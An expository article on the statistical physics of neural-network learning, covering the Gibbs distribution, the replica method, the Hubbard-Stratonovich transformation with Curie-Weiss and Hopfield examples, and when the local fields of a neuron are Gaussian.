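# Statistical physics of learning with many patterns and features: the central limit theorem and the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation

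## What does it mean to let patterns and features grow together?

The statistical physics of learning treats a neural network as a large collection of interacting parts and calculates its average behaviour, much as the theory of gases calculates pressure without following any single molecule. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. The field grew out of work on spin glasses, magnetic alloys whose atoms interact with random strengths. Its modern application to networks dates from 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield proposed a model of memory made of N two-state neurons. Later that decade, Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many patterns a single artificial neuron can store, treating the weights as the interacting parts.

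Much of the theory since then rests on two tools. The central limit theorem lets us treat a sum of many small random contributions as approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped). The Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation, an exact identity, replaces the interactions between variables with a random field that they all share. Both tools are most useful when the network and its training set are very large. But the two sizes can grow at different rates, and the kind of theory that results depends on those rates.

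### A probability for every weight vector

The simplest network is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. Its input is a vector x of N features. The neuron computes the weighted sum w·x/√N, called its local field, and outputs the sign of that sum. The weight vector w has one entry per feature. The training set consists of P patterns x¹, …, xᴾ, each with a desired output y. A loss function E(w) adds up the errors over all the patterns, for example by counting those the perceptron misclassifies.

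Instead of following one training algorithm, physicists give every weight vector a probability, the Gibbs distribution:

p(w) = P₀(w) exp(−βE(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ dw P₀(w) exp(−βE(w)).

P₀ is the distribution of the weights before training, for instance uniform over a sphere of radius √N. The normalising constant Z is the partition function. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the data affect the distribution. At β = 0 the patterns have no influence, and as β goes to infinity the probability concentrates on the weight vectors of lowest cost.

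Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, give a dynamical reason for using this distribution. If small steps downhill in cost are combined with random noise of the right kind, the weights settle in the long run into exactly this distribution. The same formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ, and let the cost be half the sum of squared errors. Then exp(−βE) with β = 1/Δ is the likelihood of the data, P₀ is the prior, and p(w) is the posterior, the distribution of beliefs about the weights given the data. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, work through a similar case, in which a hidden vector is recovered from a noisy array of numbers. One value of β there gives the Bayesian posterior, and β → ∞ gives the maximum-likelihood estimate.

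The Gibbs distribution ignores how a particular algorithm moves through the space of weights. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) reviews evidence that, for perceptrons with weights of ±1, successful algorithms end up in rare, dense clusters of solutions, whereas nearly all solutions under the Gibbs distribution are isolated. So the distribution describes typical weight vectors at a given loss, but a practical algorithm may well find atypical ones.

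### Three rates of growth

An old and very simple learning rule shows why the ratio α = P/N matters. Let a "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights w* supply the labels, and let a "student" set its own weights by Hebb's rule, w = (1/N) Σ yx, summing over the patterns. Horner and Kühn split the student's vector into a part along w* and a part at right angles to it. Every pattern adds to the first part with the same sign, so its length grows to α√(2/π). The second part is a random walk of P steps, each of length about 1/√N, and its length is therefore about √α. The chance that student and teacher disagree on a new pattern is the angle between their vectors divided by π, which gives

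generalisation error = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2α)).

The error depends on N and P only through their ratio α. It is about 42% at α = 0.1, 29% at α = 1 and 12% at α = 10. A perceptron with a thousand features and a thousand patterns does about as well as one with a million of each.

If P stays fixed while N grows, the ratio α falls to zero and the student's error rises to one half, which is pure guessing. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, make the general point that nobody should expect a useful bound on the error when the set of candidate functions keeps expanding but the sample stays the same. The same limit is more useful when the N features are the outputs of hidden units, the neurons between input and output. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, show that a very wide network trained on few patterns reduces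 to Gaussian-process regression, a standard statistical method that predicts from a fixed kernel, the matrix of similarities between patterns. The theory is simple, but it leaves out feature learning because the kernel does not depend on the labels.

The second choice is to let P and N go to infinity together with α fixed, the proportional limit. This is the classical regime in physics, and a counting argument shows why. Consider perceptrons whose weights are all ±1, so that there are 2ᴺ of them, and write exp(N s(ε)) for the number that disagree with the teacher on a fraction ε of all possible inputs. Such a perceptron fits P random patterns without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ. The expected number of survivors at error ε is then

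exp{N [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]}.

The first term is an entropy, the logarithm of a number of candidates. The second acts as an energy, since it measures the penalty for error on the data. In a magnet both quantities are proportional to the number of atoms, and their competition produces abrupt changes such as the loss of magnetisation on heating. In learning they balance only if P is proportional to N. The entropy dominates when there are far fewer patterns, and the energy dominates when there are far more. For ε = 25%, the expected number of surviving candidates grows like e^(0.13N) at α = 1 and shrinks like e^(−0.16N) at α = 2, and the exponent changes sign near α = 1.45. Haussler and colleagues use this competition to derive rigorous bounds on learning curves, and they note that experimenters too tend to describe a data set by its size relative to the number of parameters.

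The number of patterns should keep pace with the number of trained weights. For a single layer of trained weights, this rule gives the proportional limit, P = αN. A network with N inputs and a hidden layer of comparable width has on the order of N² weights if training adjusts all of them, so P should grow like N². If P grew only like N, the number of patterns per weight would vanish as N grows. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gives a closed formula for the lowest achievable error at this scale, for hidden units that square their input. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended the analysis to general hidden units. They found that with few patterns the student matches only nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights, and that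 individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons only once P/N² is large enough.

Real networks are finite, but Bordelon, Shan and colleagues argue in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* that the limit is still useful because its formulas accurately describe finite problems that are large enough.

### Why the logarithm needs averaging

Differentiating the logarithm of the partition function Z gives averages under the Gibbs distribution. The mean cost is −∂ ln Z/∂β. For any other quantity O(w), one adds J·O(w) to the exponent and differentiates ln Z with respect to J at J = 0. These averages are for one particular training set. To describe training sets in general, one must also average over the random patterns.

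Self-averaging makes this second average meaningful. A quantity is self-averaging if its value for a single random training set approaches its mean over all training sets as N grows. The number of heads in N coin tosses is self-averaging in this sense, because its relative fluctuations shrink like 1/√N. Bordelon and colleagues give a counterexample, which is two raised to the number of heads. Its mean is (3/2)ᴺ but its typical value is near (√2)ᴺ, so at N = 100 the mean is about 360 times the typical value. The partition function Z usually behaves like this counterexample, because each pattern multiplies the integrand by another random factor, whereas (1/N) ln Z behaves like the number of heads. The self-averaging of (1/N) ln Z has been proved for some models and is assumed for others. *Free energies of Boltzmann Machines* (2018) proves that its variance vanishes for a class of networks of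 random two-state neurons, while *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) assumes that large deviations from the mean are exponentially rare.

An artificial example shows how badly the average of Z itself can mislead. Let Z equal 1 except with probability e^(−N), when it equals e^(2N). Then

E[Z] = 1 − e^(−N) + e^(N),

and (1/N) ln E[Z] tends to 1. But almost every sample has Z = 1 and hence (1/N) ln Z = 0. At N = 20 the exceptional value turns up about twice in a billion draws, and still it supplies practically the whole of E[Z]. The mean of the logarithm is immune to this, because the rare event contributes only 2N·e^(−N) to it.

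Physicists call E[ln Z] the quenched average, after the sudden cooling that freezes the atoms of an alloy in random positions. The patterns are likewise frozen while the weights vary. The annealed average, ln E[Z], is much easier to compute. By Jensen's inequality it is an upper bound on the quenched average, and it is sometimes a decent approximation. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) uses it as one of two approximate theories of learning, alongside the exact quenched treatment. The count of surviving perceptrons above was also an annealed average. When the expected number of survivors tends to zero, there are almost surely none. A large expected number does not prove that a typical training set leaves any survivors, since a few rare training sets with very many survivors could account for it.

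### The replica identity

Averaging a logarithm directly is rarely possible. The usual way round starts from the expansion Zⁿ = exp(n ln Z) = 1 + n ln Z + …, valid for small n, which yields the replica identity:

E[ln Z] = lim (E[Zⁿ] − 1)/n as n → 0.

The steps so far are sound, provided that the moments exist near n = 0. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is an integral over n copies of the network, called replicas, all trained on the same patterns. This lets us average over the patterns before integrating over the weights. Steinberg, Adomaityte and colleagues explain in *Replica method for computational problems with randomness* that the copies start out independent in the same random landscape, and that averaging removes the landscape and makes them interact. If the landscape had one deep valley, the interaction draws the copies close together, and if it was flat, they hardly affect one another.

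The calculation produces a formula for n = 1, 2, 3, …, generally after taking N → ∞. The next step, taking n → 0 in that formula, is unproved. *Aspects of Statistical Physics in Computational Complexity* (2014) separates this step into two postulates. The first is that the formula for whole numbers also holds for values of n between them, and the second is that the limits N → ∞ and n → 0 can be exchanged.

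The artificial example violates the first postulate. Its moments are E[Zⁿ] = 1 − e^(−N) + e^((2n−1)N). At finite N, the replica identity gives the right answer for E[ln Z], 2N·e^(−N). As N grows, (1/N) ln E[Zⁿ] tends to 2n − 1 for every whole number n ≥ 1. Continuing this formula to n = 0 gives −1, but the correct value is 0 because Z⁰ = 1. The true function is flat up to n = 1/2 and has a kink there, which can't be detected from its values at whole numbers. The second postulate still holds, because with the true function (1/N) E[ln Z] tends to 0 whether N → ∞ or n → 0 is taken first.

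Real models can have this problem too. *The mean field theory of spin glasses* (2009) describes a function of n that stops being smooth at low temperature. *One more discussion of the replica trick* (2010) discusses moments that grow like exp(n²), too fast for their values at whole-number n to determine the values in between. Both works also report that rigorous mathematics has confirmed replica results, even though the method itself lacks a rigorous justification.

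### From millions of weights to a few numbers

The replicated integral is manageable because the averaged integrand depends on the weights only through a few order parameters, macroscopic quantities that take definite values in the large limit. For perceptrons these are overlaps. The overlap of replicas a and b is q_ab = (1/N) Σ wᵢᵃwᵢᵇ, summed over the N entries, and the overlap of a student with its teacher is R = (1/N) Σ wᵢwᵢ*. For vectors of length √N, an overlap of 1 means the two are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) uses these two overlaps for the Bayesian perceptron, where the expected error on new data follows directly from them.

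The saddle-point method then evaluates the remaining integral, ∫ dq exp(N f(q)). If f has its maximum at q*, a value of q where f is 0.01 lower contributes e^(−0.01N) times as much, which is e^(−100) when N = 10,000, so only values very close to q* matter. Near q*, f is approximately a parabola and the integrand is approximately a Gaussian of width about 1/√N. The integral is therefore exp(N f(q*)) times a factor that becomes negligible after taking the logarithm and dividing by N, and it remains only to find q* by solving f′(q) = 0. Applied to N! written as an integral, the method gives N! ≈ √(2πN)(N/e)ᴺ, which is off by less than 1% at N = 10. The method requires the number of integration variables to stay fixed as N grows. When P grows like N², the calculation involves whole matrices, and Barbier and colleagues had to combine the replica method with an integral over large matrices from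 another branch of physics.

### The four-step recipe

These pieces form a procedure that has changed little since the 1980s. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) still starts from a Gibbs distribution over weights and ends with a few equations for scalar order parameters. The steps for a student and a teacher perceptron are as follows.

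1. **Average over patterns.** Write Zⁿ as an integral over n weight vectors. The patterns are independent, so their average is a product of P equal factors, gᴾ = exp(αN ln g). If the local fields are Gaussian, g depends on the weights only through the overlaps.
2. **Decouple.** The overlaps still tie all N entries of a weight vector together. Making the overlaps integration variables in their own right, or bringing in an auxiliary field by the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation, splits the integral over the weights into N equal integrals, each over one entry in its n copies.
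3. **Find the saddle point.** The exponent is now N times a function of the order parameters, with an entropy term from the weights and α times an energy term from the patterns. Set its derivatives to zero and let n go to 0. This needs a guess about the matrix of overlaps, and the first guess is replica symmetry, the same overlap for every pair of replicas; where it fails, the remedy is a more elaborate pattern of overlaps (replica symmetry breaking).
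4. **Read off the error.** Insert the solution into the formula for the quantity of interest. For the perceptron the generalisation error is arccos(R)/π, so a student whose overlap with the teacher is 0.9 misclassifies about 14% of new patterns.

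## How does the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation separate interacting variables?

The decoupling step of the recipe deals with exponents that contain a square, such as a factor exp(aS²/2) in the Gibbs weight, where S is the sum of N variables s₁, …, s_N. Expanding the square produces every product sᵢsⱼ, so the result of summing over s₁ depends on all the other variables, and the N sums do not separate. They do separate when the exponent is linear, because exp(cS) is the product of the factors exp(csᵢ). If the variables take the values ±1, summing over all of them gives (2 cosh c)ᴺ. The Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation rewrites the exponential of a square as an average of exponentials with linear exponents.

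### The identity

For any a > 0 and any real S,

exp(aS²/2) = ∫ dx/√(2π) · exp(−x²/2 + √a·x·S),

where x runs over the whole real line. The proof completes the square:

−x²/2 + √a·x·S = −(x − √a·S)²/2 + aS²/2.

The last term does not contain x, so it comes out of the integral. The remaining integrand is a Gaussian density centred on √a·S, so it integrates to 1.

The new variable x, called the auxiliary field, acts on every sᵢ with the same strength √a·x, like a fluctuating external magnetic field. At any fixed x the sᵢ are independent, so all the dependence between them comes from the field they share. Statisticians call this a hidden common cause. For example, two ice-cream stands at opposite ends of a city both sell more on hot days, but among days with the same temperature their sales are nearly independent.

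When a is negative, its square root is imaginary and the identity becomes

exp(−|a|S²/2) = ∫ dx/√(2π) · exp(−x²/2 + i√|a|·x·S).

*Flory theory for Polymers* (2013) also proves this version by completing the square. The shift is now imaginary, which moves the path of integration off the real line. A full proof has to show that this leaves the integral unchanged, which it does because the Gaussian has no singularities and falls off fast enough at both ends. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) avoids the shift by expanding the exponential in powers of x. The odd powers average to zero, the average of x²ᵏ is 1·3·5⋯(2k − 1), and the surviving terms add up to the power series of exp(−|a|S²/2). Such care is justified, since Byczuk and Jakubczyk (2023), in *Generalized Gaussian integrals with application to the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation*, found problematic steps in the derivations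 in standard graduate textbooks.

Learning problems often involve the negative case because the cost enters the Gibbs distribution with a minus sign. If the cost is half the squared error, a pattern with error e contributes a factor exp(−βe²/2), and the imaginary version of the transformation makes the exponent linear in e. However, the integrand no longer behaves like a probability. Its imaginary part cancels, leaving an average of cos(√|a|·x·S), and for large S the positive and negative parts of the cosine almost cancel too. With a = −1 and S = 10, the average is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². This is impractical to estimate by drawing random values of x, but the formula can still be used in analytical calculations.

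The transformation came from quantum physics. Ruslan Stratonovich published it in *A method for the computation of quantum distribution functions* (1957), and John Hubbard followed with *Calculation of partition functions* (1959), which cites Stratonovich. Birman and Gorokhov explain in *Double Stratonovich-Hubbard Trick and Novel Path Integral* that the method turns the partition function of many particles that interact in pairs into a Gaussian average over partition functions of particles in fluctuating external fields. The fields are fictitious. In the quantum problem they also vary with time, but an ordinary integral is enough for the neurons and weights in this subject.

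### Many interactions at once

More often the interactions form a symmetric matrix K, and the exponent is ½ Σ sᵢKᵢⱼsⱼ, summed over all i and j. The matrix version of the identity gives each variable a field of its own:

exp(½ Σ sᵢKᵢⱼsⱼ) = [(2π)ᴺ det K]^(−1/2) ∫ dφ₁⋯dφ_N exp(−½ Σ φᵢ(K⁻¹)ᵢⱼφⱼ + Σ sᵢφᵢ).

The fields φᵢ are Gaussian with covariance matrix K. *Flory theory for Polymers* states that K must be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue would make the integrand grow without limit in some direction and the integral diverge, while a zero eigenvalue would leave K without an inverse.

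If some eigenvalues of the coupling matrix are zero and the rest are positive, the exponent is a sum of r squares, where r is the number of positive eigenvalues. Applying the one-variable identity to each square introduces only r auxiliary fields, so a network of a million neurons may need only a handful.

For a negative eigenvalue one can use an imaginary field. If the variables are ±1, there is a second way out. Since sᵢ² = 1, adding a constant c to every diagonal entry of K adds cN/2 to the exponent whatever the state, and a large enough c makes all the eigenvalues positive. Take two spins that prefer to disagree, with weight exp(−s₁s₂). Its matrix has eigenvalues +1 and −1. Adding 1 to the diagonal turns them into 2 and 0, and the weight becomes

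exp(−s₁s₂) = e⁻¹ · exp((s₁ − s₂)²/2).

One real field now suffices, and it pushes the two spins in opposite directions.

### The Curie-Weiss magnet

The simplest complete application is the Curie-Weiss magnet, which has N interacting spins of value ±1. Its energy is E = −JS²/(2N), where S is the sum of the spins and J > 0, so each pair of equal spins lowers the energy. Dividing by N keeps the total energy proportional to the number of spins, although the number of pairs grows like N². Bovier and Gayrard (1997), in *Hopfield models as generalized random mean field models*, call a model mean-field if its energy depends on the state only through some macroscopic averages. The Curie-Weiss magnet needs only one, the magnetisation S/N.

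The partition function is a sum over 2ᴺ states, Z = Σ exp(βJS²/(2N)). Applying the identity with a = βJ/N gives

Z = ∫ dx/√(2π) · e^(−x²/2) Σ exp(√(βJ/N)·x·S).

The spins no longer interact, so each sum over a single spin contributes the same factor:

Z = ∫ dx/√(2π) · e^(−x²/2) [2 cosh(√(βJ/N)·x)]ᴺ.

To bring out the dependence on N, substitute x = √(βJN)·m. Then

Z = √(βJN/(2π)) ∫ dm exp(N f(m)), with f(m) = ln[2 cosh(βJm)] − βJm²/2.

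A sum with 2ᴺ terms has become an integral over one variable, with N in front of the exponent, which is the form that the saddle-point method requires. The derivative of f is βJ[tanh(βJm) − m], and setting it to zero yields

m = tanh(βJm).

A single spin in a field of strength βJm has the average value tanh(βJm), so the solutions of the equation are the values of m at which the spins' average response to the field equals m.

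If βJ ≤ 1, the only solution is m = 0 and the magnet is disordered. Above 1, m = 0 changes from a maximum of f to a minimum, and two new maxima appear symmetrically on either side. At βJ = 1.1 they lie at about ±0.50. At βJ = 1.5, repeated substitution starting from m = 1 gives 0.905, 0.876, 0.865 and finally about 0.859, so about 93% of the spins point the same way. At this value of βJ, f is about 0.808 at the two maxima and 0.693 at m = 0. For N = 100, the integrand is therefore about 100,000 times smaller at m = 0 than at the maxima.

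The course *Statistical Physics* (2013) adds an external magnetic field to these steps, which gives m = tanh(βJm + b), where b is β times the field strength. When N is large, even a weak field determines which of the two solutions dominates, because it shifts the exponent by an amount proportional to N. *Finite Size Effects for the Ising Model on Random Graphs* (2009) leaves the factor ½ out of the cost, which amounts to setting J = 2 and puts the transition at β = 1/2.

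### Where the approximation enters

Every step up to the integral over m is exact for any number of spins. *The Curie-Weiss model with complex temperature* (2017) proves the integral formula for every N, including for complex β with a positive real part. The formula can be checked by hand for N = 2 and βJ = 1.5. The two states with equal spins have S² = 4 and weight e^1.5 each, and the two states with opposite spins have weight 1 each, so the sum is 2 + 2e^1.5, or about 10.96. In the integral, the square of 2 cosh(√0.75·x) is 2 + 2 cosh(2√0.75·x). The Gaussian average of cosh(2√0.75·x) is e^1.5 by the identity, so the integral also gives 2 + 2e^1.5. If βJ = −1.5, so that opposite spins are favored, the field is imaginary, a cosine replaces the cosh, and both methods give 2 + 2e^−1.5.

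The calculation becomes approximate when one replaces the integral with the peak value of its integrand. At βJ = 1.5, the exact value of (1/N) ln Z is 1.197 for two spins, 0.911 for ten and 0.818 for a hundred, while the saddle-point value is 0.808. For large N the gap is about 0.94/N. The integrand has two equal peaks, which accounts for ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of the 0.94, and the width of the peaks accounts for the rest.

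Correlations between spins show the same division. *The Curie-Weiss model* (2019) derives an exact formula at finite N in which the average of a product of ℓ different spins equals the average of tanhˡ(βJm) over the distribution of the auxiliary field. For a system of only two spins at βJ = 1.5, the exact correlation is tanh(0.75) ≈ 0.635. The saddle-point method puts all the weight at m = ±0.859 and gives 0.859² ≈ 0.737, the correct value for a very large magnet. Without an external field, the average of one spin is exactly zero at every finite N because the two peaks balance, so a magnetisation of 0.859 describes only one of the peaks.

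The auxiliary field m equals the magnetisation S/N plus independent Gaussian noise. Before summing over the spins, the joint weight of field and spins is exp(−βJNm²/2 + βJmS). For a given state of the spins, this is a Gaussian in m with mean S/N and variance 1/(βJN), so the noise disappears as N grows. With 10,000 spins and βJ = 1.5, its standard deviation is about 0.008.

The integral also describes fluctuations, which the height of its peak alone does not. *Curie-Weiss Model under ℓᵖ constraint and a Generalized Hubbard-Stratonovich Transform* (2024) applies the transformation to the scaled sum W = S/√N below the transition, where βJ < 1. For large N, N ln cosh(√(βJ/N)·x) is close to βJx²/2, so the weight of the field becomes exp(−(1 − βJ)x²/2), a Gaussian of variance 1/(1 − βJ). W is also Gaussian in this limit, with the same variance. Interacting spins can therefore still obey a central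 limit theorem, though at βJ = 0.5 the variance is twice that of independent spins.

This variance diverges at βJ = 1 because the quadratic term of f vanishes. The exponent near the peak is then −Nm⁴/12, so typical values of m shrink like N^(−1/4) instead of 1/√N, and their distribution is not Gaussian. The leading value of (1/N) ln Z is still correct, but a quadratic approximation would give the wrong fluctuations.

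### A memory with a fixed number of patterns

In the Hopfield network, the spins are neurons and the interactions store patterns. Write ξ_μi = ±1 for entry i of pattern μ, where μ runs from 1 to P. The overlap of a state with pattern μ is (1/N) Σᵢ ξ_μi sᵢ. The cost is

E = −(N/2) × (sum of the squared overlaps with the P patterns),

so states close to a stored pattern have low cost. Leonid Pastur and Alexander Figotin had studied this model as a magnet in the 1970s, before Hopfield arrived at it independently.

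*Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) shows that, with one pattern, replacing each sᵢ by ξᵢsᵢ turns the network exactly into the Curie-Weiss magnet with J = 1, so no new calculation is needed. The overlap takes the place of the magnetisation, and at β = 1.5 the network reproduces about 93% of the pattern correctly.

With P patterns the exponent is a sum of P squares, and each needs its own auxiliary field. After the same rescaling as before,

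Z = (βN/(2π))^(P/2) ∫ dm₁⋯dm_P exp(N f(m)), with

f(m) = −(β/2) Σ_μ m_μ² + (1/N) Σᵢ ln[2 cosh(β Σ_μ m_μ ξ_μi)].

*The solution of the Hopfield model with Gaussian patterns* (2026) describes the transformed model as two layers, one of N neurons and one of P Gaussian hidden units, which are the auxiliary fields. Neurons interact only with hidden units, and the strength of each connection is an entry of a pattern.

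Setting the derivative with respect to m_μ to zero gives

m_μ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξ_μi tanh(β Σ_ν m_ν ξ_νi).

The tanh is the average value of neuron i in the combined fields, so the right-hand side is the average overlap with pattern μ. The auxiliary field at the saddle point therefore equals that overlap. At finite N the two differ by noise, as in the magnet. *The Retrieval Phase of the Hopfield Model* describes the distribution of the fields as that of the overlaps convolved with a Gaussian, with variance 1/(βN) for each pattern.

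The patterns are random, so in principle the calculation still requires a quenched average, but for fixed P this needs no replicas. Neuron i enters f only through its P signs ξ_1i, …, ξ_Pi, which have only 2ᴾ possible combinations. With three patterns and 1,000 neurons, each of the eight combinations occurs about 125 times. As N grows, the law of large numbers turns the sum over neurons into an average over the 2ᴾ combinations, and this average is the same for nearly every choice of patterns.

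*Inverse problems in spin models* (2010) reports that for β < 1 all the overlaps are zero, so the network retrieves no stored pattern. For β > 1 the states of lowest free energy (−1/β times ln Z) have a nonzero overlap with one pattern and none with the rest. This overlap satisfies m = tanh(βm), the same equation as for the magnet, so the other stored patterns do not affect it in this limit.

The saddle-point equations also have solutions that mix several patterns. Suppose each neuron takes the majority value of its entries in three random patterns. Each neuron then matches any given one of these patterns with probability ¾, so the network's overlap with each pattern is ½. At low temperature this state is a local minimum of the free energy, and a network that starts nearby can get stuck in it. However, its energy per neuron is −0.375, higher than the −0.5 of a correctly recalled pattern,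 and raising the temperature removes these mixtures before it removes the states that recall a single pattern.

The argument about combinations of signs needs many more neurons than combinations, which for 1,000 neurons rules out more than about nine patterns. According to Bovier and Gayrard, an early proof by Koch and Piasko had the same limit, 2ᴾ < N, and was the only rigorous result of its kind for a growing number of patterns until 1992. New proofs then showed that the free energy equals that of the Curie-Weiss magnet whenever P/N tends to zero, however slowly. At P = αN the Hubbard-Stratonovich identity still holds, and *Free energy of the Hopfield model* (Ali, Boursier and colleagues, 2026) starts from it. But there are now αN fields to integrate over, so the saddle-point argument for a fixed number of variables no longer applies. The small noises in the fields also together form a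 vector of length about √(α/β).

### Fixing the order parameter directly

The Curie-Weiss magnet has a second solution, which makes the magnetisation an integration variable from the start. A Dirac delta function δ(y) is an idealised spike at y = 0 with area 1, so inserting

1 = N ∫ dm δ(Nm − S)

into the partition function changes nothing. It does allow one to replace S/N by m wherever it occurs. The constraint still ties the spins together, but the delta function is itself an integral of exponentials, δ(y) = ∫ dk/(2π) · e^(iky), and these are linear in S. Summing over the spins one by one then gives

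Z = (N/(2π)) ∫ dm ∫ dk exp{N [βJm²/2 + ikm + ln(2 cos k)]}.

The saddle point lies at an imaginary value of k. Writing k = i·m̂ turns the bracket into

βJm²/2 − m̂m + ln(2 cosh m̂).

The new variable m̂, the conjugate variable of m, is the field that each spin would need to have the average value m. Differentiating with respect to m gives m̂ = βJm, and differentiating with respect to m̂ gives m = tanh m̂. Substituting the first equation into the second reproduces m = tanh(βJm).

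If we solve for m̂ first, at a given m, the second and third terms add up to the entropy per spin, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p = (1 + m)/2 is the fraction of spins pointing up. The exponent is then an energy term plus the entropy of the states with magnetisation m, as in the count of surviving perceptrons.

For βJ = 1.5, both methods give an exponent of 0.808 at the saddle point, but their exponents differ elsewhere. At m = 0.5, the Hubbard-Stratonovich exponent is 0.764 and the delta-function exponent is 0.750. The delta-function exponent describes the magnetisation itself, while the Hubbard-Stratonovich exponent describes the magnetisation blurred by the noise in the auxiliary field. This difference does not matter for finding the saddle point.

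The Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation is the natural choice when the exponent is a square or a sum of a few squares. It needs one new variable per square and, for positive a, the integrand is real and positive, which makes exact results at finite N easier to obtain. However, it only works when the exponent is quadratic. If three-way attractions give the magnet a weight exp(NβJm³/3), there is no square to linearise, but the delta function still works and leads to m = tanh(βJm²). The Hopfield network also requires the delta function when all neurons update simultaneously instead of one after another, because its equilibrium distribution then contains the logarithm of a cosh of the overlaps instead of their squares. Gardner's perceptron requires it too, because averaging over patterns puts the overlaps between replicas inside a logarithm.

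## When is the summed input to a neuron Gaussian?

The first step of the recipe averages over a random pattern and treats the local fields as Gaussian. The central limit theorem makes this plausible because each field is a sum of N small random terms. But the theorem applies only if the weights satisfy a further condition and are chosen independently of the pattern, and trained weights are not independent of it.

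### Fields at fixed weights

Fix n weight vectors w¹, …, wⁿ of length √N and draw a pattern x whose N entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The local fields are h_a = wᵃ·x/√N. Each has mean zero. Products of two different entries of x average to zero, so the covariance of h_a and h_b is

E[h_a h_b] = (1/N) Σ_j w_jᵃ w_jᵇ = q_ab,

the overlap of the two vectors. This much is exact at any N.

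The shape of the distribution follows from its characteristic function, the average of exp(i Σ_a k_a h_a), which determines a distribution completely. The average of e^(iyx) over x = ±1 is cos y, and the entries are independent, so

E exp(i Σ_a k_a h_a) = Π_j cos y_j, with y_j = (1/√N) Σ_a k_a w_jᵃ.

Now take the logarithm and use ln cos y = −y²/2 − y⁴/12 − …. The squares add up to an expression in the overlaps:

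ln E exp(i Σ_a k_a h_a) = −½ Σ_ab k_a q_ab k_b − (1/12) Σ_j y_j⁴ − ….

The first term on the right is that of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix q. The remainder vanishes as N grows if every y_j becomes small, since Σ y_j⁴ is at most the largest y_j² times Σ y_j². Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, carry out this derivation for a neuron whose output is the sign of sin(λh), which flips repeatedly as the field h increases. Other independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 give the same quadratic term. If the inputs are Gaussian, the remainder is zero, so Bordelon and colleagues can treat the fields in their regression example as exactly Gaussian.

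A Gaussian with mean zero is determined by its covariances. The average of any reasonable function of the fields over a pattern therefore depends on the nN weights only through the n(n − 1)/2 overlaps between different weight vectors, so these overlaps are the order parameters of the theory.

Benatti and colleagues give two caveats. First, if two replicas coincide, their overlap is 1 and the matrix q has no inverse, so the usual formula for a Gaussian density does not apply. The limit is still Gaussian, but it lies entirely on the line h₁ = h₂. Second, ±1 inputs give discrete fields at finite N. With 100 equal weights, the field can only be −10, −9.8, −9.6 and so on up to 10, so the limit describes the probabilities of intervals, not the height of a density. Jumps in the output at certain field values do not matter in the limit, because a Gaussian of variance 1 gives each of those values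 probability zero. They matter a little at N = 100, because the field is exactly zero for about 8% of patterns and the perceptron's output is then undefined.

### No weight may dominate

The y_j become small if the largest weight, divided by √N, tends to zero, which means that no single weight contributes a nonvanishing fraction of the squared norm. For weighted sums of this kind, the Lindeberg condition of probability theory reduces to this requirement.

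Most weight vectors easily satisfy this condition. In a vector drawn at random from the sphere, the largest weight contributes roughly (2 ln N)/N of the squared norm, or about 0.2% when N = 10,000.

The fourth cumulant, E[h⁴] − 3(E[h²])², measures the departure from a Gaussian, for which it is zero. Cumulants of independent terms add, and a ±1 variable has fourth cumulant 1 − 3 = −2, so the field has

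fourth cumulant = −2 Σ_j w_j⁴/N².

With 100 equal weights this is −0.02. The Edgeworth expansion, which Helias and colleagues list among the methods for networks of finite width, uses such small cumulants to correct the Gaussian. Here it lowers the probability of a field near zero by 0.25% of its Gaussian value. This matches direct counting, which gives a 7.96% probability that the field is exactly zero, compared with 7.98% from the Gaussian density times the spacing of 0.2 between possible values.

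If one weight carries half the squared norm and the other 99 share the rest equally, the fourth cumulant is about −0.5, and it stays there however large N becomes. The field is ±0.71, with the sign set by the heavily weighted input, plus nearly Gaussian noise of variance ½. Its distribution has a flat top and thin tails, with 3.4% of patterns beyond ±2, compared with 4.6% for a Gaussian.

When a few weights dominate, the overlap R also no longer determines how often the student and teacher disagree. Suppose the inputs are ±1, the teacher's field is x₁ and the student's is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. The two never disagree, because 0.6x₂ is too small to change the sign of the student's field. But their overlap is 0.8, for which the Gaussian formula arccos(R)/π predicts disagreement on about 20% of patterns.

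### Trained weights depend on the patterns

So far the weights were fixed before the pattern was drawn. Training does the opposite, and Hebb's rule shows the consequence in its simplest form. Train a perceptron on P patterns with random labels, using w proportional to Σ yx, and rescale w to length √N. For a new pattern, label times field is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For a pattern in the training set, it is

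1/√α + z,

where z is again Gaussian with variance 1. The extra term is the pattern's own contribution to the weights. It changes each weight only slightly, but all N changes push the field in the same direction. At α = 0.25 the mean is 2, so the perceptron classifies about 98% of its training patterns correctly, and half of the new ones.

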